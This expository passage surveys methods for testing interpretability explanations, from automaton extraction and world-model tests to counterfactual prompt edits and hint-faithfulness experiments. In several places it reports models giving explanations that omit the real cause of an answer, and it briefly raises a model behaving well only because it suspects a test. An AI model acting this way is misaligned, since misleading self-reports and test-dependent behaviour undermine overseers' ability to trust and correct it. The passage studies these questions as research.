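Researchers in process mining routinely measure both coverage and exclusion. They use a log of events in a business process, such as the fuelling and loading of aircraft, to build a model of which sequences of activities can occur. Fitness, which corresponds to coverage, is the share of the behaviour in the log that the model allows. Precision, which corresponds to exclusion, is the share of the behaviour the model allows that appears in the log. The log takes the place of the network in this comparison. A model that allows every activity at any time is called a flower model.

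In *Precision and Fitness in Object-Centric Process Mining*, Adams and van der Aalst (2021) scored three models of one synthetic log. For each event, they compared the activities the model allowed after the history leading up to that event with the activities that followed the same history in the log.

| Model | Fitness | Precision | Events left out of precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower model | 1 | 0.25 | 0% |
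| Most frequent sequences only | 0.31 | 0.95 | 54% |
| Appropriate model | 1 | 0.57 | 0% |

The flower model and the appropriate model have the same fitness, so only precision distinguishes them. The 0.95 leaves out every event whose history the narrow model could not reproduce, which makes it less impressive than it looks. In a smaller example about flights, a model had a fitness of 1 but a precision of 0.89 because it allowed passengers to pick up their baggage before anyone had unloaded it.

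Precision is harder to define than fitness. According to Tax, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *The Imprecisions of Precision Measures in Process Mining*, the first measure divided the number of different sequences in the log by the number the model allows. Any model with a loop allows infinitely many sequences, so it scored zero. Later measures mostly compare the log and the model step by step. Tax and colleagues set out five axioms for precision measures. Under three of them, allowing more unseen behaviour must never raise a model's precision, a flower model must score below every stricter model, and two models that allow the same sequences must get the same score.

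None of the measures they examined met all five. One measure gave a flower model, which permits any sequence, a score of 0.33, but gave the same model 0.52 when it was drawn differently. A stricter model, in which every sequence had to start with the same activity, scored 0.44, lower than the redrawn flower model. Anyone designing a score for what an interpretability explanation rules out could similarly check whether an explanation that permits everything scores lowest.

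A log records only what happened, so a sequence missing from it may still be possible. Interpretability researchers are not limited to logs, because they can run any string through a network and see whether the network accepts it.

### Extraction by queries and counterexamples

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, made use of this advantage. A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a vector of numbers after each. The researchers combined such networks with L\*, an algorithm from 1987 that learns an automaton by asking questions. For the network that rejects "bb", it could go like this:

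1. **Membership queries.** The algorithm asks whether the network accepts certain short strings. The network accepts the empty string, "a" and "b".
2. **Hypothesis.** The algorithm builds the smallest automaton that fits the answers. So far that is the one-state automaton that accepts everything.
3. **Equivalence query.** The algorithm asks whether this automaton agrees with the network on all strings. The reply is a counterexample, "bb", which the automaton accepts and the network rejects.
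4. **Refinement.** The counterexample suggests a new experiment, which is to add a b to each string and see what happens. The empty string stays acceptable, "b" does not, and "bb" was unacceptable already. The algorithm needs a state for each of these cases, which gives the three-state automaton above.

The algorithm then makes another equivalence query, and continues until it gets no more counterexamples.

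An exact answer to an equivalence query would require checking infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues approximate it with a second, rougher automaton. They divide the space of the network's vectors into regions, treat each region as a state, and compare the two automata. If the automata classify a string differently, the researchers run it through the network. If the network's classification differs from the first automaton's, the string is a counterexample. Otherwise the rougher automaton is wrong, so they split one of its regions and search again.

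Every counterexample found this way is genuine, because it has been checked against the network. But the two automata can agree with each other and both be wrong about the network. In one of 54 experiments on small random languages, the search stopped at a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly. The rough automaton starts with a single region, so the search could even stop at an automaton with one state. To prevent this, the researchers supplied one string that the network accepts and one that it rejects, and checked both at every equivalence query, so an automaton that accepts everything would fail on the rejected string.

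Searching for counterexamples worked much better than sampling strings at random. The researchers trained two networks to recognise balanced brackets mixed with letters, and both classified all of their roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. Each counterexample added one more level of nesting to the extracted automaton. For one network, the search reached eight levels in 400 seconds, while random sampling reached two. The search also found an unbalanced string that this network wrongly accepted.

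Another network was trained to recognise simple email addresses and reached 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search found that it accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem", which contain no @ sign. Random sampling found nothing new in 400 seconds. These strings show that the network had not learned what an email address is, but they don't count against an automaton that also accepts them, because an automaton extracted from a faulty network should have the same faults. The researchers got no usable automaton from this network, as the last one had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings.

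### Fidelity and the two kinds of error

Many studies instead compare the automaton with the network on a fixed test set. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, define fidelity as the share of test strings on which the two agree:

fidelity = 1 − |A △ N| / |X|

X is the test set, A and N are the sets of test strings that the automaton and the network accept, and A △ N contains the strings in only one of the two sets. A string that the automaton wrongly accepts therefore counts the same as one it wrongly rejects.

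If most test strings belong to one class, an automaton that ignores its input can have high fidelity. Of the 1,048,576 strings of length 20, only 17,711 (1.7%) lack "bb". If a network accepts exactly those strings, an automaton that rejects everything has a fidelity of 98.3% and a coverage of zero on the full set. Low fidelity is also hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues extracted one automaton with a fidelity of only 0.40 from a network that was 99% accurate, and the fidelity doesn't show whether the automaton accepted too many strings or too few.

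Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, report the two errors separately. A type I error is a string that the automaton accepts and the network rejects, which lowers exclusion. A type II error is a string that the network accepts and the automaton rejects, which lowers coverage. Their method records runs of the network, arranges them in a tree and merges states in which the network's vectors are similar. Merging adds strings to the automaton's language, and the network may reject some of them. With too few recorded runs, the automaton may reject strings that the network accepts. Type I errors are therefore a reason to merge less, and type II errors are a reason to collect more runs.

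Fidelity was 100% on all seven Tomita languages, a standard set of small languages that includes the strings without "000", so both error rates were zero and separating them added no information. Separating them would be more useful for a case like the automaton with a fidelity of 0.40.

The choice of strings can also hide one kind of error completely. da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, extract grammars for nested structures such as brackets. They observe that an earlier method of this kind queried the network only on well-formed sequences, so if a network also accepted a malformed sequence like ")(", the extracted grammar would omit that behaviour. They therefore query the network on malformed sequences too, and estimate how far its behaviour departs from any grammar of the type they extract.

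Their method needs only yes-or-no answers, so it works on transformers, the architecture behind current language models, as well as on recurrent networks. The transformers in their experiments had learned bracket languages, which are far simpler than English. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) formally translates transformers into automata with numerical weights, but concludes that realistic vocabularies pose a computational barrier to verifying practical language models this way.

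### Has the network learned a known automaton?

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts with an automaton, such as the rules of a game or the street map of a city, and tests whether networks trained on sequences it produced have learned it. The usual test is whether the network's next move is legal. The paper proves that a network whose next moves are always exactly right has recovered the automaton, but a network that is nearly always right may have learned almost nothing about it.

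Their example is a simplified game of Connect Four. Players take turns dropping disks into seven columns until the board is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. Suppose each column holds 1,000 disks, and a model picks a column at random whatever the state of the board. Its next move is legal in more than 99% of states. This model is a flower model, since it allows every move at any time.

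The better test relies on the Myhill–Nerode theorem. In the smallest automaton for a language, any two states have at least one continuation that is legal from one and illegal from the other. The boundary between the states is the set of such continuations that don't begin with a shorter one. In the "bb" example, the boundary between states 1 and 2 is the single symbol b, which is legal only from state 1. Boundaries in Connect Four are longer, because a column has to fill up on one board before it fills up on the other. For one pair of boards, the shortest boundary continuation had 4 moves and the longest had 30. Both boards allowed the same next moves, so a test of single moves would not distinguish them.

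For two sequences s₁ and s₂ that lead to different states, Vafa and colleagues measure:

- **Boundary recall:** the share of the true boundary continuations that the network accepts after s₁ but not after s₂.
- **Boundary precision:** the share of the network's own boundary continuations that are legal after s₁ but not after s₂.

The random Connect Four model accepts every continuation after every sequence, so its boundary recall is zero for all pairs. The terms are reversed here too. If the explanation is "the network follows this automaton", boundary precision measures coverage and boundary recall measures exclusion, because recall is the share of the predicted distinctions that the network makes.

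Vafa and colleagues test distinction with pairs of sequences that lead to different states, and compression with pairs that lead to the same state. Sequences that lead to the same state allow the same continuations, so the network fails the compression test on a pair if it accepts any continuation after one sequence but not after the other. Because language models give every symbol some probability, a continuation counts as accepted only if the network gives each of its symbols a probability above 1%.

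### The map of Manhattan

The main experiment used Manhattan's 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The researchers turned routes between the start and end points of taxi rides into sequences of directions, such as "north, east". They trained one transformer on shortest routes, one on shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and one on random walks. All three produced valid routes between new pairs of points at least 96% of the time, and 97% of the first transformer's routes were the shortest possible.

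| Training data | Legal next turn | Probe finds the current intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

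The two transformers trained on shortest routes make only about a fifth to a quarter of the distinctions that the city map requires, even though the first two columns suggest that all three transformers have learned the map. These two also usually treat two routes to the same corner, with the same destination, as if they led to different places. A probe can read the current intersection from their activations more than 90% of the time, so the information is present even though the transformers don't use it consistently.

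The researchers also reconstructed the street map implied by the routes of the transformer trained on random walks. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and would have needed flyovers across other streets. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes, at the same rate as the transformer's errors, and reconstructed a map from those. This map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so random errors at that rate do not explain the transformer's map.

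A practical test forced the transformers to take detours by replacing some of their turns with other legal ones. When 1% of turns were replaced, the share of valid routes from the transformer trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to 69%, and when 10% were replaced, it fell to 8%. For the transformer trained on random walks, 97% of routes were still valid when half of the turns were replaced.

That last result makes the low compression scores harder to interpret. The transformer trained on random walks failed the compression test half the time but handled detours well. The compression test is very strict, because a pair fails if even one continuation is just above the 1% threshold after one route and just below it after the other. In these three transformers, robustness to detours matched the distinction scores better than the compression scores, but three is too few to establish a rule.

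Two models trained on the board game Othello showed a similar pattern. They did about equally well on the older tests, but on the new measures the one trained on artificial games did well and the one trained on championship games did badly. When the researchers forced unexpected moves, the first model still played nearly perfect games and the second failed immediately. The researchers also gave eight language models puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but its compression precision was 0.21 and its distinction recall was 0.56.

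*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) later extended the idea to neurons in transformers that write out intermediate steps. Its compression measure tests whether prompts that lead to the same state activate nearly the same neurons, and its distinction measure tests whether prompts that lead to different states activate different ones. Both measures are needed, since a network that activated the same neurons for every prompt would score perfectly on compression and zero on distinction. The paper concludes that these transformers do recover the automaton.

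*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) drops the restriction to finite automata and searches for adversarial sequences that lead a model to make an illegal move. It calls a model sound if the model's chosen next move is legal after every legal sequence that can be continued. This is a demanding test of coverage because a single illegal move fails it, but it does not test exclusion. In the "bb" example, a network that always continued with "a" would be sound, even though it would never write a "b".

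### Rules for attention heads

Recurrent networks carry everything they remember in one vector, which makes states a natural way to describe them. Attention heads in transformers instead look back at earlier positions and copy information from them. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, therefore describe them with rules about which words appear in the text. They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of every attention head in GPT-2 small, and looked for three types of rules that predict when a dictionary feature fires:

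- **Skip-gram rules** promote a feature when one item follows another at any distance. If a Canadian city appears earlier in the text and the current word is "speaks", the head promotes "English".
- **Absence rules** suppress it. If the city is Montreal, the head does not promote "English".
- **Counting rules** depend on how often a word occurs, or on whether one word occurs more often than another.

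One feature fires on "com" when "://" occurs earlier, as at the end of "http://video.cnbc.com", but it does not fire on "http://twitter.com". An attention head distributes a fixed amount of attention, and "twitter" draws some of it away from "://", which weakens the signal that activates the feature. Anyone who read only the texts on which the feature fires would miss this exception and conclude that it detects the ends of web addresses. The skip-gram rule that the feature fires on "com" after "://" is therefore an over-approximation, and adding "unless the text contains twitter" makes it more exact.

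Friedman and colleagues found a possible distractor like "twitter" for most of the features they examined. They identified the distractors from the network's weights, so they also checked the effect on real text. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that matched a skip-gram rule also contained the distractor, and features activated more weakly on those texts on average. For features in the first layer, they also inserted the distractor into texts that had activated the feature. Activation fell further with each extra copy, up to the four they tried. Because the averages show only weaker activation, some distractors may reduce a feature's activation without silencing it.

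Most features needed around 100 skip-gram rules for a good description. A list of these rules predicts that a feature fires if any rule matches, so adding a rule can raise coverage but can't remove cases that the list wrongly permits. Only absence rules, or counting rules with a similar effect, can remove those cases.

The evaluation could easily miss those cases because it used random texts as the inactive examples, as many tests of feature labels do. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this favours recall over precision. The insertion experiment is better evidence for absence rules because it creates the near misses that random sampling leaves out.

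### Transformers that convert into programs

Three of the same researchers had proposed a more direct approach in 2023. They restricted a transformer's architecture so that, after training, it can be converted into a Python program that people can read to see what the network does. *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) trained such transformers on nine small tasks and looked for errors that ordinary tests miss.

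One source of trouble was that earlier work scored programs by how many output symbols were correct, though most of these tasks need a complete answer. The best addition program got 75.1% of the symbols right but only 2.7% of the complete answers. For ranking numbers by how often they occur, the figures were 82.9% and 16.5%. The one-state automaton for strings without "bb" also scored far better on single symbols than on whole strings.

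Even perfect accuracy on complete answers could mislead. In one task, the program has to replace each number in a list with the number of times it occurs, so [1, 5, 1, 2] becomes [2, 1, 2, 1]. One program got every answer right in its sampled test set, but when Lee and colleagues gave it seven copies of the number 4, it answered with sixes. Its code shows that it counts to seven correctly, but seven is missing from its list of possible answers because no training example had that answer.

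A second program for this task, run on all 335,922 possible inputs, failed on 42. The inputs were lists of one to seven numbers, each with six possible values, and every failure contained a number that occurred six or seven times. A test on 3,000 inputs drawn uniformly at random would have a 69% chance of finding no error. Five versions of the network were then retrained from random starting points with added examples of higher counts, and all five answered every input correctly. The same repair was harder to apply to sorting, where one of five versions passed the complete check after about 30 exploratory training runs.

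The extracted program may also differ from the network it came from. During training, these transformers can blend several options at each step and only later settle on one. An addition network that was still blending gave 90.5% correct answers. The program extracted from that same version was easy to run and check, but it described a different computation and got only 14.2% right.

The program for frequency ranking had over 2,000 lines. Lee and colleagues could trace individual wrong answers through it, but they could not recover the whole ranking algorithm. A correct answer lists each number once, with the most frequent first and tied numbers in the order in which they first appeared. The formal specification used in an automated check of this task left out the rule for ties, so a program that broke every tie the wrong way would have passed, even if a solver had covered every possible input.

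## Explanations of behaviour in words: testing them by changing the prompt or the activations

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a user's prompt that asked for a short story about two shows from a list of 14. Qwen3-8B, a small language model, picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses to this prompt. The reasoning it wrote before answering attributed the choice to the show's popularity. But the show was also first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

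If an explanation such as "the model chose the show because it was a hit" is right, removing the named cause should make the behaviour rarer, and changing only things the explanation treats as irrelevant, such as the order of the list, should have no effect. This explanation failed the second test. It may still be partly right, since fame could add to the advantage of being listed first. Putting an obscure show at the top would help to find out.

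Coverage and exclusion apply here if each case is a factor in the prompt. B is then the set of factors that change the behaviour when edited, and P is the set that the explanation names. Removing a named factor tests exclusion, because the behaviour will stay the same if that factor doesn't matter. Changing unnamed factors tests coverage, because any change in behaviour reveals a cause that the explanation missed.

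### Explanations that mention everything

An early test measured only coverage. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) inserted words into questions, kept the cases where the model's answer changed, and checked whether its new explanation mentioned the inserted word. The test found unfaithful explanations for 37% to 59% of questions, depending on the model and dataset. But Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that a model could pass every time by repeating the whole question as its explanation.

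This flaw made Llama 2 70B's explanations look better on common-sense questions than on a task about pairs of sentences. The explanations left out 24% of the inserted words that had changed the answer on the common-sense questions, compared with 29% on the sentence pairs. But the common-sense explanations repeated much of the question and mentioned influential words hardly more often than other words. The correlation between a word's influence and its appearance in the explanation was 0.08 for the common-sense questions and 0.41 for the sentence pairs.

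In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025), the same researchers proposed a simpler version that needs only four counts:

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Here a and b are the numbers of influential words that the explanations mention and omit, and c and d are the same for words without influence. Suppose 50 of 1,000 inserted words change the answer:

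| Explanations | Influential words mentioned | Other words mentioned | Coverage | Exclusion | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 45 of 50 | 855 of 950 | 90% | 5% | 0 |
| Selective | 30 of 50 | 20 of 950 | 60% | 60% | 0.58 |

Siegel and colleagues proved that a model can get a perfect score on the original test even if its explanations have no connection to what influenced it, but its expected φ can't then be above zero. Because φ also depends on how rare influential words are, they proposed another score that compares explanations of different lengths. Across 75 models, larger ones generally did better on every measure. All of these tests check only whether a word appears, so an illogical explanation that mentions the right words would pass.

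A broader test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 said it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say the same about pork belly, but it didn't. Predictions based on the explanations were right about 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and explanations that people found more plausible didn't lead to better predictions. This score includes only questions for which the explanation implies an answer, so an explanation that implies almost nothing can score well. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured how varied those questions were.

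### How CHIVE finds and tests causes

Karvonen and colleagues, working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, built a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to run such tests on behaviour that nobody planted. It has four steps:

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. Most prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour, which then stays fixed.
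3. An agent edits the prompt to test possible causes, usually 10 to 15 times. The model answers each edited prompt 30 times, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 applies the fixed question to every response.
4. A judge rates from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. Investigations with a score below 8 are dropped.

In one investigation, Gemma-3-27B had to explain code that contained the function randomNum(max, min). It usually wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the correct range is 2 to 11. The table shows how often it got the range wrong after some of the edits.

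| Edit | Wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename the parameters "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Remove the surrounding code | 93% |
| Add a comment saying what each parameter does | 73% |
| Ask the model to find bugs | 43% |

The agent concluded that Gemma relied on the names instead of the arithmetic. Renaming the parameters nearly eliminated the error, while removing the surrounding code made little difference. But the agent also listed as "refuted" the idea that Gemma avoided criticizing the code to stay helpful, even though asking it to find bugs halved the error rate. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of these written explanations to be incomplete or partly wrong, so they use only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth.

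Testing an edit requires repeated responses because the model's answers vary. If a behaviour occurs half the time and an edit has no effect, two batches of 10 responses will still differ by at least 50 percentage points about 4% of the time. With batches of 30, a gap that large occurs less than once in 5,000 comparisons.

The researchers took up to four claims from each investigation, each that a particular edit changes the behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit had moved the rate by at least 50 points and false if the change was at most 15, and left out the cases in between. The false claims are hard negatives because the agent had judged those edits promising enough to try. A separate model described the edits without knowing their effects, so the wording could not reveal the answer.

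For Gemma, 4,714 prompts led to 1,408 investigations and 4,433 claims. The researchers balanced true and false claims and removed claims with vague mechanisms, effects that did not recur, or edits that changed several things at once. This left 1,294 claims for Gemma, and the same process left 1,497 for Qwen3-8B.

Single edits can miss a cause when another cause is enough to produce the same behaviour, as with the two paths in the small network. If either of two phrases produces a behaviour, removing only one will change nothing, but an explanation that ruled out that phrase as a cause would be wrong.

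### Do tools that read activations help?

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three interpretability tools: an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words; and a sparse autoencoder with labeled features. An AI agent read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true, either without a tool or using one up to five times. The table shows the AUROC on the 1,294 Gemma claims for three agents.

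| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any agent's score, and two clearly lowered Gemini's. The tools also didn't help on Qwen3-8B, on the unfiltered claims, or when the researchers allowed more tool use and tried to improve the agents' instructions.

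The tools' outputs usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly included the causal link for three of 479 true claims (0.6%). Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the agent's prediction raised its AUROC by only 0.001, so the conversation already contained nearly all of that information.

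The descriptions could also mislead. In one case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. But the autoencoder's descriptions of the activations mentioned famous streamers, and "xqc" is one, so the agent wrongly concluded that the default didn't matter.

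Overall, the autoencoder made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Opus recognized 63% of the edits that mattered, down from 73%, and correctly dismissed 81% of those that didn't, up from 74%. On this set of claims, coverage fell by ten points while exclusion rose only from about 76% to 79%.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, had found a similar problem in earlier tests of such tools. One method for describing activations correctly answered 64% of factual questions about Llama 3's inputs, but so did a copy of Llama 3 that saw only the text. This score was therefore no evidence that the method revealed anything about the model's internal workings. Comparing these tools with a model that only reads the text serves the same purpose as comparing other explanations with a null model.

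Some researchers value the tools mainly as a source of hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases where a natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause, and gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour. For each case, the models' first three guesses included the published cause in at least 60% of attempts. The sample is small, but it suggests that thinking of a plausible cause is often easier than finding out whether it is right.

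The evaluation covers only causes that someone can change by editing a prompt. It also excludes steering and patching, because an agent that could intervene on the model could nearly run the experiment it was supposed to predict. Nobody knows the best possible score, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edited prompt.

In their blog post (2026), Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic's safety reports use such tools on more sophisticated behaviour, often to find out what a model believed. But a statement such as "the model viewed the bypass as legitimate" is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it thought otherwise, which is a causal claim. They recommend treating causal claims from these tools as "suggestive evidence". A commenter on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum version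 of the post, considers the test fair and the result evidence against the tools, but argues that the case for using them is strongest in other situations, such as when a model might be behaving well only because it suspects a test and researchers may be unable to write a prompt realistic enough to remove the suspicion.

### Training models to predict the effects of edits

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on 36,824 claims and Qwen3.5-397B on 40,368. The labels for these claims are noisier because they are based on 10 responses per prompt instead of 30. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), which reused CHIVE to produce training data, also used 10 responses per prompt. On claims from new investigations, both Qwen models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 reading the same conversation.

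The training carried over to questions with planted hints, although it had not included any. The hint had changed the model's answer in half of the test cases. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted in nearly every case that removing the hint would change its answer, so its coverage was almost 100% but its exclusion was 50%, the base rate. After training, it identified 82% of the hints that mattered and wrongly flagged 9% of the others when the hint was a user's opinion about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute, so exclusion rose to about 90%. On quiz questions the figures were 83% and 53%, so exclusion was only 61%. The larger model almost never flagged a hint wrongly, but even after training it identified only 11% of the opinions and 45% of the quiz hints that mattered.

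The trained models seem to have learned general facts about their behaviour instead of inspecting themselves. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about one of them, the other predicted that model's behaviour as well as the model itself did.

Training models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits, but misled strong models with specific claims that were often wrong. Even Opus 4.8 failed one version of this test. When asked to explain a model's verdict on a personal dispute, it always attributed the verdict to the user's opinion, even when that opinion had made no difference.

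### Does the explanation make use of the real cause?

A prompt edit can show that a hint changed an answer, but not whether the model draws on the hint when it later explains that answer. This was the question in Eftekharizadeh's expert-hint experiment. The effect of the hint was clear from asking 2,116 questions with and without it:

| Model | Increase in the hinted wrong answer | Explanations that mention the hint |
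|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 points | 1.37% |

The explanations have very poor coverage, since they nearly always omit a major cause. The low rates could mean that the hint doesn't affect the computation that produces the explanation, or that it does but the explanation leaves it out.

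To distinguish these, Eftekharizadeh had the model explain the same wrong answer, X, every time and compared prompts in which the expert favoured X with prompts in which the expert favoured another wrong option, X′. Changing the hint in this way shifts the probabilities for the first word of the explanation. An intervention's effect, Δ, is the fraction of that shift it reproduces, so an intervention with Δ = 1 has moved the probabilities as far as changing the hint does. The evidence for a causal claim is then

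specificity = Δ(I_C) − Δ(I₀)

where I_C is the intervention that should act through the hint, and I₀ is its matched null, an intervention of the same kind that carries no information about which option the hint named.

Each of the three favourable statistics had to be tested against a different null. In Qwen3-1.7B, the 24 most important components recovered 2.42 times as much of the effect as random components of the same type and layer. On a separate set of questions, the ratio was 1.85, below the pass mark of 2. Patching in activations from the answering stage moved the explanation by 0.194, but activations from a prompt with a different hint moved it by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from patching in foreign activations, whichever hint they carried, and Eftekharizadeth traced it to activations being inserted at the wrong positions in the text. Once the positions were corrected,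 the part of the effect that depended on the hint was indistinguishable from zero.

### Why scrambled labels reproduced most of the effect

The third statistic came from a direction that predicts which option the hint named. For each question i, the researcher records how the activations change when the hint switches from X to X′:

dᵢ = hᵢ(X′) − hᵢ(X)

From many such differences, the method estimates a vector β for each option. The direction v for a new question is β_X′ − β_X, scaled to length 1. Erasing it means subtracting the part of the activations that lies along it:

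h → h − (h · v)v

For the scrambled null, each training question keeps its difference dᵢ but gets random option labels, and the same method fits the directions again. Another null is a random direction drawn to match how the activations vary overall. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B, the strongest case, as percentages of the effect of changing the hint itself. The ranges cover three random versions of each null.

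| Erased direction | Effect | Specificity against this null |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the real hints | 0.28% | |
| Fitted to scrambled labels | 0.17% to 0.22% | 0.07 to 0.11 points |
| Random, with matching geometry | −0.10% to −0.03% | 0.32 to 0.38 points |

The scrambled direction may come so much closer to the real one than the random direction does because the real and scrambled directions are both weighted sums of the same differences dᵢ. Scrambling changes only the weights, so the scrambled direction can still reflect how any change of hint alters the activations, even though it carries no information about which option the hint named. The random direction also reflects differences between questions that have nothing to do with the hint.

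The size of the edits does not explain the result, because the scrambled edits were between 0.83 and 1.04 times as large as the real ones. Edits can differ in size even if all directions have length 1, since erasing a direction removes however much of the activations lies along it. Scrambling also changed the number of pairs of options, with the random labels producing many more than the real hints had.

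The scrambled direction reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. Passing required the upper end of this share's confidence interval to be below 50%. The remaining effect was reliably above zero in two of the three versions, so the model may have made some small use of the hint at this point. But even the full effect was less than a third of one percent of the effect of changing the hint.

### The result that passed

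Eftekharizadeh tested Llama-3.2-1B after the other three models, under the same rules. Erasing the hint direction had no clear effect. A second intervention replaced the part of the activations along that direction with its value from the prompt with the other hint, and this had an effect of 0.047%. Scrambled directions reproduced only 16 to 23% of that effect, and random directions 1 to 4%. The result met every condition set in advance.

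However, the real edits were about three times as large as the scrambled ones and twelve times as large as the random ones. If the effect grows in proportion to the size of the edit, scrambled edits of equal size would have reproduced roughly 40 to 65% of the real edits' effect, and the result might not have passed the test. Eftekharizadeh reports both the pass and the difference in size, but did not rescale the edits afterwards.

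A second problem affects all four models. The answer under discussion stays at X, so changing the hint from X to X′ also makes the expert disagree with that answer. An intervention might change the explanation by conveying only that the expert disagrees, and not which option they chose.

### "Not established" and "absent"

Eftekharizadeh counts a positive result as evidence of causal use only if it beats its matched null, the edits are comparable, and the experiment changed only the variable in question. A negative result shows only that causal use is "not established", because the hint could still reach the explanation through several positions at once, a non-linear code, or untested components.

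CHIVE's negative result has the same limits. Three tools failed to improve predictions, but the activations may still contain the causal information. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that better tools might extract it, or that it may exist only in the network's weights or circuits.

Because of this asymmetry, researchers can't treat a weak experiment as proof that something is missing, and no number of failed tests would refute the claim that an explanation uses the hint somewhere in the network. A negative result can rule out more if the claim specifies a route and a minimum effect. After the positions were corrected, the patching experiment put any hint-specific effect at no more than about 2% of the effect of changing the hint. That makes a large effect by this route unlikely, but only for the components patched, in one small model and on 40 questions.

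## Proofs that hold for every input in a domain

Testing a sample can show that failures are rare, but not that there are none. A proof covers every case in a stated domain, including those nobody tried. In a small domain, testing every case is a proof. When Lee and colleagues ran their retrained counting programs on all 335,922 possible lists and found no errors, they proved the programs correct on that domain.

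Most domains have far too many inputs to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts. A proof about all of them must handle many inputs at once, and an explanation of the network can help group them.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a domain and a claim, and tries to prove the claim for every input in the domain. It is sound if every claim it certifies is true, and complete if it certifies every true claim.

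Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1 and two hidden units that each copy x:

output = first unit − second unit + 0.5

The output is always 0.5, so the claim "the output is above 0" is true. Three programs could check it:

- **Random testing** tries 1,000 inputs, finds no failure and accepts the claim. It is right here, but it is unsound, because it would probably also accept a network that fails only in a tiny gap between the tested inputs.
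- **Interval bounds** work out that each unit lies between 0 and 1, so the output must lie between −0.5 and 1.5. This method is sound but incomplete. It can't certify the claim because it ignores the fact that the two units always move together.
- **Interval bounds with splitting** divide the domain into four equal parts. Within each part, the units can differ by at most 0.25, so the output is at least 0.25 and the program certifies the claim.

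The range from −0.5 to 1.5 over-approximates the network's outputs, so any claim that holds for the whole range also holds for the network. Exact verifiers are too slow for realistic networks, so *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses bounds of this kind to find a set of pixels that guarantees an image classifier's answer. If the bounds are too loose, the method can't discard any pixels, and the explanation is the entire image, which is correct but as uninformative as the label "any text".

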